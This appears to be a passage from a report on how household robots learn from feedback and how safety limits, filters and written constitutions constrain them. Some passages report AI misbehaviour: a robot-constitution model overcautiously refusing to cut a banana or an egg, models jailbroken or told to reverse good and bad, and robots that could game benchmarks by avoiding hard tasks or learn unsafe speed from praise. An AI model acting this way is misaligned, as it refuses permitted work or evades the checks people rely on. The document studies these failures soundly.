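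The expert's 20 seconds have an advantage of 0, which would normally get a negative label. RECAP labels them positive anyway, as it does every takeover. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always act in the best way and that taking over can disrupt the task. Because of this rule, the robot also learns the operators' habits. If an operator always folds the sleeves behind the shirt, the robot learns that this is the right way, even if the shirt's owner prefers them in front.

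Finally, the program retrains the policy on all of this data. Each action comes with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", so the policy learns which actions go with each label. When the robot goes back to work, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces actions of that kind. Each round of retraining starts from the original general-purpose model, not the previous round's version. The researchers found that this kept the policy from drifting.

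### Faster folding, and one collar

Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of each task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The varied laundry included 11 kinds of item, but the researchers measured success on one of the most difficult, a button-up shirt. Folding varied laundry was the only task with a final success rate below about 90 percent.

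The robot also improved without takeovers. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the successes per hour rose by 50 percent. In a test of assembling cardboard boxes, each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an expert could step in. The robot's output fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. A company that sent every new version to its customers immediately would have made their robots slower at first.

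Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its practice data, so most of these results show how much a robot can improve at a familiar workplace. They also set up a robot in a new home, where it folded laundry for over two hours without interruption. By Physical Intelligence's count, it folded 50 items that were new to it, or about one every two and a half minutes. The result is promising, but it comes from one home, and there are no figures for how the earlier model would have done there.

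Another experiment comes closer to teaching a preference. The researchers counted a T-shirt as correctly folded only if the collar was centred and facing up, and they started each attempt with the shirt in a position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The direction a collar faces is largely a matter of taste, so RECAP can apparently learn a particular style of folding if someone marks which attempts match it.

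But the researchers chose this style, and a family could not easily teach the robot its own style this way. A household that washed ten T-shirts a week would need more than two years to reach 1,200 attempts. Someone would also have to judge every fold and lay out the next shirt, since RECAP still relies on people for both. Each round of retraining averaged about 200 hours on a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip, although a company could spread the work over many chips.

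A manufacturer could work around this by training the robot in several styles and letting each owner choose one. These models already take written instructions, so an owner might only need to ask for the collar to face down. Amin and colleagues did not test this.

RECAP's reward also favours speed in every home. A robot that folds a shirt in 100 seconds gets a higher total reward than one that takes 150 seconds to fold it equally well. An owner with a sleeping baby might prefer the slower, quieter robot, but the reward does not measure noise. Annotators could mark noisy attempts as failures, but only if they knew that this household minds noise.

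### Weave's laundry folders

Weave, a Physical Intelligence partner, builds robots for the home and has placed earlier commercial versions in businesses around San Francisco. Physical Intelligence (2026) published Weave's account of using Physical Intelligence's models to fold laundry. When the robot cannot fold an item presentably, Weave's remote specialists step in.

Weave compared two versions of a Physical Intelligence model. Both had trained on demonstrations of the laundry task, but only one had Weave's data in its pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns general skills from many sources. Including the data led to 42 percent fewer missed grasps and 50 percent fewer interventions per load of laundry. Weave counted a missed grasp only when the robot failed to grip the clothing at least twice in a row.

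This is evidence that data from robots at work can improve the model they run on, though the method differs from RECAP. Weave does not report how many loads it measured, and the number of interventions depends partly on when a specialist decides to step in. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Weave says it folds laundry for customers in homes as well as laundromats, but it filmed all the deployments in its videos at a San Francisco laundromat.

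A laundromat is a good place to collect this kind of data because it has clothes of many sizes and fabrics, and its customers mostly want the same thing, a neat pile. But the robot learns little there about how a particular family likes its towels folded or which child owns the blue socks. Because data from different sites is pooled, deliberately bad data from one site could also affect robots at others.

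Ultra, another partner, uses the models to pack orders in warehouses. Its staff also step in when a robot gets stuck, and their interventions supply data for the next version of the model. Under these arrangements, the company using the robot gets a usable result straight away, because a person finishes the job the robot could not.

### Waiting for NEO

1X, a Norwegian-American company, plans to bring a similar arrangement into private homes. Its humanoid robot, NEO, weighs 66 pounds and has a soft knitted covering. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists the price as $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later.

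People who ordered NEO in October 2025 did not necessarily secure a delivery date. The deposit, $200 according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), buys a place on a waiting list. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the company does not promise when it will invite a customer to buy the robot. The terms also state that the published performance data are only a general illustration and not a warranty.

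The first year's production sold out within five days, according to Oitzman of the trade publication The Robot Report, but in spring 2026 the new factory's robots were going to 1X's own research and home-testing programmes. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that private customers would get the first robots by the end of the year. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". Some employees were using only the robot's head to control their home electronics.

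None of these reports gives the number of robots in customers' homes, so as of early December 2026 that number is uncertain and may be zero. The following is mostly based on 1X's promises, and use by families has not yet shown how well the robots work.

### The operator inside the robot

1X promises that NEO will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, which the launch announcement describes as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done." Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the operators wear virtual-reality headsets. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that they can see through the robot's cameras and hear through its microphones.

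These operators may be more than a backup. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, acknowledged that the operators would do most of the work at first. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) argues that 1X should embrace remote operation. Crowe writes that nobody has shown a humanoid doing all of a household's laundry, from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. A remotely operated robot could earn money from cleaning or care long before it could work alone, and the operators' work would provide training data. The argument is a year old, but it still fits the evidence from Weave and Ultra, whose robots rely on remote staff for the hard cases.

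Operators can also satisfy a preference without the robot learning it. Suppose an owner asks for the big mugs to go at the back of the cupboard, and the operator puts them there. The recording shows only arms placing mugs on a shelf. Unless 1X stores the request with the recording and trains on both, the robot may learn how to hold a mug but not where this owner wants it. A family could get good service for months and find out only when the operators withdraw that the robot has learned few of their preferences.

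### What owners can set, forbid and teach

NEO's owners can give it a list of chores and a time to do them. An app will let them decide when an operator may take control and which tasks the operator should do. The Jerusalem Post reports that operators cannot take over without the owner's approval. Owners can also have the software blur people so that the operator cannot see them.

Owners can also mark parts of the home as off limits, but press accounts differ on what this means. The Robot Report describes zones that the robot will never enter, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes rooms that it is not allowed to enter under remote control. The difference matters to parents who want the robot to stay out of a nursery whether it is acting on its own or under remote control.

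Customers can also teach NEO a task by demonstrating it with a headset and hand controllers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. This is the most direct way for an owner to influence how the robot moves. A demonstration could in principle capture a preference as well as a skill, since someone who shows NEO how to fold a towel also shows how they like it folded. However, The Next Web does not explain whether the demonstration would change only that customer's robot or a model shared by every NEO, in which one family's way of folding would be a single example among thousands.

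In its launch announcement, 1X promises that NEO will also remember context from past conversations and "adapt its responses over time." Of 1X's promises, this one sounds most like personalisation, but the company's examples are birthday reminders, grocery lists and progress in language lessons. A robot could use the same memory to store a rule about mugs or towels, as TidyBot did with its summaries, although 1X does not describe NEO doing this.

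1X also rules out some objects. Børnich told reporters that NEO cannot pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR. NEO can lift over 150 pounds, according to the launch announcement, so the weight limit may be stricter than the motors require. The pre-order terms limit the robot to personal, domestic use but do not list forbidden objects. Customers receive the full terms of sale only when they buy.

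These exclusions could be awkward in practice. 1X's website shows NEO unloading a dishwasher, as OODA Loop points out, and dishwashers often contain sharp knives and, just after a wash, hot plates. The owner would have to remove these first, or the robot would have to recognise and avoid them. It is unclear from the published exclusions whether software enforces them or whether an operator could override them.

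### What goes back to 1X

1X wants recordings from customers' homes because "if we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," Børnich said, according to Ynetnews. He describes privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more get a robot that works better. But owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to 1X's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

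It is unclear how much an owner would lose by opting out. If 1X trains one model for everyone, a household that shares nothing will still benefit when robots in other people's kitchens learn to open dishwashers. It would lose more if its robot needed recordings to learn where the family keeps its plates, although 1X could reduce that loss by storing such details on the robot. Owners could make an informed choice only if 1X explained what each kind of data is used for.

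1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does not provide that explanation. It covers website visits, orders, messages and job applications, but does not mention video or sound recorded by a robot in someone's home. Koetsier was still calling the robot "upcoming" a year after the policy was written, and 1X may give owners a separate policy with the robot. That policy would need to state how long 1X keeps the recordings, whether operators' sessions count as training data, and what happens to recordings of guests who never agreed to them. It would also need to meet any legal duties that come with updating a robot after sale.

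### Learning a task or a preference

NEO has several competitors, and press coverage describes their chores more than their learning. OODA Loop mentions a cheaper household robot from SwitchBot. *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (Abdullahi) mentions Panther, a humanoid from UniX AI designed for chores such as making breakfast and cleaning rooms. Neither article covers whether these robots learn from their owners' feedback, though a manufacturer may claim this elsewhere.

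The evidence suggests that Physical Intelligence's and 1X's robots mainly learn how to complete tasks. RECAP's reward depends on whether the shirt is folded and how quickly. Weave measures grasps and interventions. In a press release about its World Model, software that helps NEO act in unfamiliar situations, 1X says the robot can "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios." Owners' preferences affect the robots mostly through settings, such as a schedule or a no-go zone.

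There is a good case for making robots reliable before personalising them. A robot that has learned how a family likes its shirts folded is of little use if it drops half of them. A reliable robot would also be easier to personalise, because its owner could choose between good folds instead of correcting bad ones.

The drawback is that someone at the company usually defines success. Annotators decide what counts as a neat fold, and operators decide how to fix a crumpled one. Their choices then affect every robot that runs the model. This hardly matters for folding a collar, but the same process could determine how close a robot comes to a toddler or how long it waits before clearing a slow eater's plate.

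A simple experiment could show whether a robot has learned its owner's preference. One household would teach its robot to fold towels in thirds, and another would teach the same model of robot to roll them. Each robot should then handle new towels its household's way, and still do so after the manufacturer's next update. Neither RECAP's experiments nor 1X's launch announcement includes such a test.

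## Safety limits that owner feedback must not change

A family that likes its towels rolled should be able to teach its robot to roll them. The family might also praise the robot for bringing the laundry quickly. If the quickest route passes a toddler playing on the floor, the robot learns from that praise to hurry past the toddler, even though few parents would want it to.

One way to discourage this is to subtract a penalty for risk from the reward. Suppose the robot can take a fast route past a child or a slow route around the child, and it has learned from its owner that the fast route has a reward of 2 and the slow route 0.5. The fast route has a risk of 0.4, the slow route has none, and the penalty is 10 times the risk. The fast route scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the slow route 0.5, so the robot takes the slow route.

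The owner then has a busy month and keeps approving of quick deliveries, which raises the fast route's reward to 5. The route now scores 5 − 4 = 1, and the robot takes it, although the child is in as much danger as before. Doubling the penalty would only delay the problem, because the robot would switch to the fast route once the reward passed 8.5.

A hard constraint removes every option above a fixed risk before the robot compares rewards. The table uses a limit of 0.05.

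| Method | Reward for the fast route | Fast route's score | Slow route's score | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | Slow |
| Penalty | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Fast |
| Hard constraint | 2 | Excluded | 0.5 | Slow |
| Hard constraint | 5 | Excluded | 0.5 | Slow |

The constraint works only if feedback cannot change either the limit or the risk estimate. If the owner's approval also retrained the network that estimates risk, and lowered its estimate for the fast route from 0.4 to 0.04, the robot would hurry past the child without breaking its limit.

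### Deciding which updates to keep

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a hard constraint on learning that allows a humanoid to adopt an update only if the updated robot stays within an "admissible region" of safe states. They have not built such a robot, but they describe what it would need and which parts already exist.

They describe the robot's state by five components: its policy, its perception, its memory (including stored skills), its workflow for dividing tasks into steps, and its body. The body here means what the software knows about the hardware, such as how the sensors are calibrated and how the motors are performing. An update takes the form

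new state = E(old state, experience, learning settings)

where E is any procedure that turns experience into a lasting change. In these terms, FEAST's checked edits change the workflow and RECAP's retraining changes the policy. The learning settings can change too, on a slower schedule, so the robot may also alter how it learns.

The state stays fixed while the robot moves and makes decisions every few milliseconds to seconds. Updates happen over hours to months, which leaves time for checks that would be far too slow during a movement.

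The robot's goal is to maximize its lifetime usefulness minus two penalties, one for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes and one for losing old skills. A large enough gain in usefulness can outweigh either penalty, but no gain can justify leaving the admissible region.

Suppose that, after weeks of praise for speed, the learning program proposes a faster way of walking with the laundry. The proposal has five layers of protection:

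- **Trust region.** This limits how much one update can change, so that a harmful change is small enough to notice and undo. The limit tightens when the robot's predictions are uncertain. After a gripper replacement, for example, the robot could make only small changes to its grasp until it had more experience with the new hand.
- **Verification gate.** The program tries the new walk in a physics simulator or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the results of actions. It could simulate meeting a child in the hallway and reject the update if the robot came too close.
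- **Monotonicity.** No protected safety skill may get worse. A faster walk might improve the average delivery but lengthen the distance the robot needs to stop, in which case this check would reject it.
- **Alignment check.** This compares the robot's goals with what its operator and users intend. It matters most when the robot generates its own rewards or practice tasks, since a person may never have looked at them.
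- **Human envelope.** People can pause learning, restore an earlier version, and lock components such as a tested walking controller or a safety rule. This is the only layer that still helps after the robot has adopted a bad update.

The program runs the checks that need the least computation first, so it can reject an oversized change without simulating it. If every layer fails, there may still be physical protection. Nguyen and colleagues cite SafeFall, which predicts when a humanoid is about to fall and changes its posture to soften the impact. Its developers tested it on a full-sized robot in rope-induced falls at 3 metres per second. But SafeFall protects the robot's vulnerable parts and would do little to protect a child underneath it.

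### The gaps in existing robots

Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces monotonicity. Enforcing it is difficult because a robot has to forget some things. After a gripper replacement, it should discard what it learned about the old gripper's strength but still let go when someone's finger is in the way. Nobody yet has a reliable way to separate what a robot should forget from what it should keep.

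A study of self-modifying software agents found that risks built up through their models, memories, tools and workflows, and that their safety training could weaken as they accumulated memories of their own. Robots carry an added risk from changes in their bodies, which existing safeguards largely ignore. If a worn brake makes the arm stop later than the software expects, some movements that pass the simulator's check will be unsafe on the real robot. Robots also have no clear signal that their user's preferences have changed, so the alignment check may rely on outdated ones.

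The researchers think the most important gap is the lack of a suitable benchmark. Most tests score a robot at one moment, and a robot that chooses its own practice tasks could score well by avoiding difficult ones. The researchers propose four measures of how a robot changes over time.

Suppose a robot completes 90 percent of its tasks before a gripper replacement. Its success rate is 50 percent at the first update step after the replacement, 70 percent at the second and 86 percent at the third. The researchers count a robot as recovered when its success rate returns to within a chosen margin of its old level. With a margin of 5 percent, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent, which this robot reaches two steps after the first.

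- **Adaptation rate** is 1 divided by the number of steps to recovery, here 1/2 = 0.5.
- **Transient cost** is the total performance lost along the way, here 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.64.
- **Forgetting rate** is the average drop in old skills from their best level. If folding has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 and carrying has not changed, it is 0.05.
- **Safety-regression rate** is the share of steps at which the robot is outside its admissible region. One step in 20 gives 0.05.

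The safety-regression rate would always be zero if the constraint worked perfectly, but it needs measuring because the checks can fail. Protected skills also need their own check because the forgetting rate is an average, which can be low even after a serious loss. For example, a robot with 20 skills that forgot only how to stop for a child would still have a low forgetting rate.

### Limits during training

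Engineers can also build a limit into the policy while it trains. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program maximises reward while keeping a quantity such as risk below a limit. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the risk multiplied by an adjustable weight. The program raises the weight when the risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below. When the fast route's reward is 5, a weight of 10 is too small, so the program would keep raising it. At 11.25, the fast route's score falls to 5 − 11.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, which equals the slow route's score. Above that weight, the slow route scores higher.

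However, these methods usually limit the average risk. A robot that took the fast route on one trip in eight would have an average risk of 0.4 / 8 = 0.05, which is within the limit, but the child would still face a risk of 0.4 on that trip.

Among the training methods that Nguyen and colleagues review, CBF-RL restricts what a robot may try while it is learning. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate safety system running after training. GentleHumanoid trains a robot to respect a force limit. The training program varied the limit between 5 and 15 newtons and gave the policy the current value as an input. After this training, the G1's arm yielded to a push of about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. Two policies without this training yielded only at 24.6 and 51.1 newtons.

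Because the force limit is an input, someone can change it without retraining the robot. But training does not guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit. It could still push too hard in a situation its training did not cover, and later retraining on owners' feedback could make it follow the limit less reliably. Researchers are now extending this kind of training to vision-language-action models. *SafeDojo* (2026), for instance, combines safe reinforcement learning with a world model.

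### Limits on each movement

A runtime filter checks each command before the motors receive it. Retraining the policy changes the commands but not the filter, so the filter is a good place for limits that feedback must not change.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. For a robot near a child, h could be the distance between them minus a minimum of 0.5 metres. The standard condition, which *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) sets out for robot arms, is

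rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot is 0.8 metres from the child, so h is 0.3. The robot may approach at up to 0.3 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.3. At 0.6 metres the maximum is 0.1 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres the robot can come no closer. The filter picks the permitted command nearest to the original one, so it leaves safe movements alone.

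*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) tested such a filter on a robot arm. A user deliberately commanded the arm to move into obstacles, and the filter kept the whole arm clear of them. The arm also travelled back and forth between two points more than 25 times in under four minutes, so the filter still allowed it to work. However, the obstacles in these tests did not move, and the researchers mapped them once at the start. A toddler can run towards the robot, which reduces h even when the robot stands still.

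A household robot needs many limits at once. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) presents a filter that can handle hundreds in real time, though Morton and Pavone warn that a badly designed filter can make an arm much worse at its task. Limits can also conflict, for instance when a robot reaches into a cabinet and every movement brings some part of it too close to a wall. Nguyen and colleagues describe a filter that then relaxes the limits while keeping the violations as small as possible. A manufacturer would have to decide in advance which limits the filter may relax, so that the robot might scrape a cabinet door but not squeeze a hand.

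Safety filters also need the positions of obstacles. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that one earlier filter for humanoids got them from a headset, and another assumed that the layout was already known. The study instead used a depth camera mounted on the robot, which is closer to what a home robot would need.

### Written rules

A filter that measures distance cannot detect hazards such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or giving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) addresses such cases with a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. A model that processes text and images takes the rules as input and checks whether an instruction would break them.

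The Google DeepMind researchers generated many of the rules automatically. They started with images of people and robots doing everyday tasks and had AI models add a danger, such as a small child next to the robot. A model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the scene, along with rules against the unsafe ones. To refine a rule, a model invented a situation in which following it would be a mistake, amended the rule to cover that situation, and repeated the process.

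"Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety" compared 339 constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. The model used was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. In a second test, the model was told to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, to measure how much the rules protected against harm when the model's own judgement was compromised.

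| Rules | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The generated constitution improved ordinary performance by only about four points. The gain in the second test was much larger, partly because the questions differed. The model classified instructions by whether they broke the rules when it had a constitution, and by whether they were undesirable when it did not. "Undesirable" is more ambiguous, so answers about it are easier to reverse.

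Even with the best constitution, the model got about one instruction in eight wrong. That constitution was also about 300,000 characters long, more than most families would read. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3 percent across the two tests, against 84.3 percent for the long one.

The model was sometimes overcautious. In a live demonstration, it refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not count the second objection as a clear failure, because some people would agree with it.

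They also propose running the constitution on a separate "safety brain" that checks the commands from the robot's main model. They have not built the full system, but they tried this check on seven dangerous driving situations in which an attacker had tricked the main model. With some constitutions, the second model classified all seven correctly.

Later tests suggest that models have more trouble perceiving danger than knowing the rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), models understood danger better in text than in video and reasoned poorly about the physical limits of a particular robot. Smaller models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

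*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenario was a written question. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate does not estimate how often the same failure would happen in a home. However, a rule against giving knives to children will not prevent the failure if the robot doesn't notice the child.

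Models that control real robot arms also rarely refuse hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test that gave three models five such tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark for whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. The accompanying model can also bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. In November, the company released a test of whether people can trick robots into breaking their rules. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*. That is a strong result against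 deliberate tricks, but it doesn't show how a robot would respond to well-meant feedback, such as a parent's praise for fast deliveries.

### Whose limits?

All of these checks depend on some model of the home. A risk limit of 0.05 won't protect a child behind the sofa if the robot wrongly estimates the risk there at 0.01. Designers can make the robot more cautious when its estimates are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues describe a filter that predicts where a person's hand will move and keeps a wider margin when the prediction is uncertain. This helps only if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. Combining checks that fail for different reasons is therefore safer. For example, a limit on the arm's force still protects a child whom the cameras missed.

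A fixed limit can also be wrong for a disabled user. FEAST's original minimum distance kept food too far from Aimee Whitneck's mouth until the researchers lowered it. Force limits raise the same problem. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 5 newtons is gentle enough for holding a balloon, while 15 is strong enough to help someone stand up. Limiting every robot to 5 newtons to protect children would make the robots useless to some of the people who need them most. Sermanet and colleagues similarly point out that a factory may want robots to freeze when people are nearby, but a hospital may need them to keep working.

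Their answer is to let people review a constitution and add or remove rules to suit the setting. This would help a disabled user, but it would also let an impatient owner delete the rule about knives. A stricter arrangement would let users tighten limits but not loosen them beyond the manufacturer's maximum. The robot would apply the lowest limit that anyone had set:

limit in force = the lower of the manufacturer's limit and any user's limit

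If the manufacturer allows a risk of up to 0.05 and a parent asks for 0.02, the robot uses 0.02. If another user asks for 0.20, the limit stays at 0.02. When the parent withdraws the request, the limit returns to 0.05. Users could also add limits in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters in simulation that accept instructions of the form "avoid the [object]".

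This arrangement suits limits where a lower value is always safer, such as how fast a robot may carry a knife. It does not suit the force of an arm that helps people stand, since too little force could let someone fall. For limits like this, the manufacturer could set a range and have an occupational therapist choose a value within it for each user and task. The same procedure could allow exceptions to other limits when someone needs them. The robot should record each exception, apply it only to that user and task, and make it easy to undo.

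Someone still has to choose the original limits, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to prefer limits that let robots work quickly and rarely stop. Laws and safety standards can restrict their choices, but any single limit will be too strict for some homes and too loose for others. Letting feedback set the limit would not solve this, because the limit would then depend on whoever gave the robot the most feedback, and toddlers, who give none, would have no influence on it.

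## A caregiver and a care recipient who want different things

Safety limits rule out some of a robot's behaviours, but household members can still disagree about the rest. The pairwise update described at the start cannot settle these disagreements, because it treats all answers as coming from one person.

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for robots whose users want different things. Its example is a frailty assessment, in which a robot takes an older adult through a questionnaire and physical tests of balance and walking. Suppose a balance test goes wrong. The caregiver wants the care recipient to repeat it so that the result is valid, but the care recipient is short of time and wants to move on. The robot has to decide whether to repeat the test.

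This is a worked scenario, not a trial with families. The researchers collected typical reasons from healthcare professionals and care recipients, then calculated what the robot would decide. They did not test whether people would accept its decisions.

### From reasons to a decision

The method turns everything relevant into arguments, which are statements that can support or attack one another. The two options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", are arguments that start with equal scores. The users' reasons and the robot's observations, such as a possible risk of falling, are also arguments. For example, "I'm short on time" supports "don't repeat" and attacks "repeat". Some arguments affect the options only through other arguments. "A family member is waiting" supports "I'm short on time", and the caregiver can attack it by replying that the tests won't take any longer.

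Each argument has a base score b between 0 and 1, which represents its importance before the robot considers the other arguments. The robot then calculates

E = total strength of supporters − total strength of attackers

and uses it to find the argument's final strength:

strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is above 0

strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²), if E is 0 or below

If an argument has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.3, then E is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. E² / (1 + E²) is therefore 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

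The robot calculates how strong each argument is, starting with those that nothing supports or attacks and ending with the two options, then picks the stronger option. If the options tie, it can ask the users for more reasons. It needs this calculation only when the users' preferences conflict. If the caregiver wants to repeat the test and the care recipient doesn't mind, the robot repeats it.

### A loss of balance changes the outcome

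In one of the researchers' examples, the caregiver gives two reasons to repeat failed tests: people often misunderstand a test the first time, and they deserve a second chance. The care recipient gives one reason not to repeat them, which is a lack of time. Every base score is 0.5. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. For "don't repeat", the supporting arguments become opposing ones and vice versa, which gives a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat.

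The care recipient then loses balance while standing with their feet together. This observation supports the argument that there is a risk of falling and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. This argument attacks "repeat", so E becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strength of "repeat" falls to 0.495 and that of "don't repeat" rises to 0.505, so the robot will not repeat the remaining tests. The decision changes immediately, without retraining, and anyone can trace it to the loss of balance.

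Users can also change how important a reason is. In another example, the caregiver wants to skip repeats because many patients are waiting, and gives this reason a base score of 0.9. The care recipient wants an accurate result and scores that reason 0.7, so the robot doesn't repeat. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers their score to 0.6, and the robot starts repeating.

The robot's first decision in the balance example is troubling. Before the loss of balance, it chose to repeat a test that the care recipient had declined, because the caregiver had given two reasons and the care recipient only one. A care recipient should be able to refuse a physical test without having to give more or better reasons than the caregiver.

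The outcome also depends on who decides how the arguments are linked. Two reasons weighted 0.5 each add 1.0 to E if both support an option directly, but only 0.6 if one supports the other. The care recipient's next appointment and waiting relative count only indirectly, as support for the argument about being short on time. When Civit and colleagues switched on every argument in the case where the caregiver wants to repeat, each direct link changed an option's strength by between 0.11 and 0.15, while the indirect links changed it by about 0.01 or less. The researchers also consider giving more weight to caregivers' health arguments, since caregivers may know more, but warn that this could reduce the care recipient's autonomy.

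### How much the risk of falling matters

The researchers then calculated the decision for every possible combination of arguments, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat | Arguments included | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | All | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Care recipient | All except risk of falling | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver | All | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
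| Caregiver | All except risk of falling | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The risk of falling makes the robot much more cautious about repeating a test, whichever person wants to repeat it. But the table's percentages are of combinations, not patients. Any one of four warning signs activates the risk argument, so it is active in 15 of every 16 combinations. It might be active much less often among real patients, and the robot would then repeat tests more often than in the table.

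In a sensitivity analysis of the case where the care recipient wants to repeat the test, the researchers varied the base score of the risk argument from 0 to 1. As the score rose, the robot repeated the test less often, and eventually it never did when the risk was present. A clinic could use this score to set how cautious its robot is.

At the default score, however, other arguments can outweigh the risk. When the caregiver wanted to repeat, the robot still chose to repeat in 11.7 percent of the combinations in which the risk argument was active. A limit that no member may vote away therefore has to be a hard constraint outside the map.

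A family would also need a way to add its reasons to the map. In the frailty scenario, users choose from a prepared list. The researchers suggest that a language model could extract arguments from what people say, but they have not built this.

### Three rules, three winners

A household could ignore the reasons behind its members' preferences and combine their scores with a simple rule. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each rate three possible times of day for vacuuming, where a higher score is better.

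| Option | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total | Lowest score | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: morning | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Y: afternoon | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Z: evening | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

Choosing the highest total gives the morning, making the worst-off member as well off as possible gives the afternoon, and following the majority's first choice gives the evening.

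The rules disagree because they make different assumptions about how to compare people. Adding up scores assumes that a point means as much to Ana as it does to Ben. If Ana uses bigger numbers than the others, she gets more influence than she should. The worst-off rule assumes that the robot can tell who is worse off, so that Cal's 3 really is worse than Ana's 5. If Ana scores harshly and all her scores should be 10 points higher, the total still selects the morning, but the worst-off rule switches to the evening. Majority voting avoids comparing scores by counting only each person's favourite, so it ignores that the evening is worth nothing to Ana.

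Members can also misreport their preferences, in a different way under each rule. If the robot adds up scores, Ben can get the evening by raising his score for it from 6 to 9, which brings its total to 15. Under the worst-off rule, members can gain by exaggerating their dislikes. Ana can get the morning by claiming that the afternoon is worth only 1 to her. Under majority voting, members can misreport their favourite. If Cal's favourite were the afternoon, each option would have one vote, and Ana could rule out the evening by voting for the afternoon too.

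Users can get their way by exaggerating under Civit and colleagues' method, just as they can when scores are added up. In the example with the waiting patients, the care recipient could have won at the start by claiming an importance of 1.0 instead of 0.7. The researchers suggest that a future version could detect users who manipulate the outcome. This kind of exaggeration is milder than deliberately false feedback, but it would be common in a family that knew how its robot made decisions.

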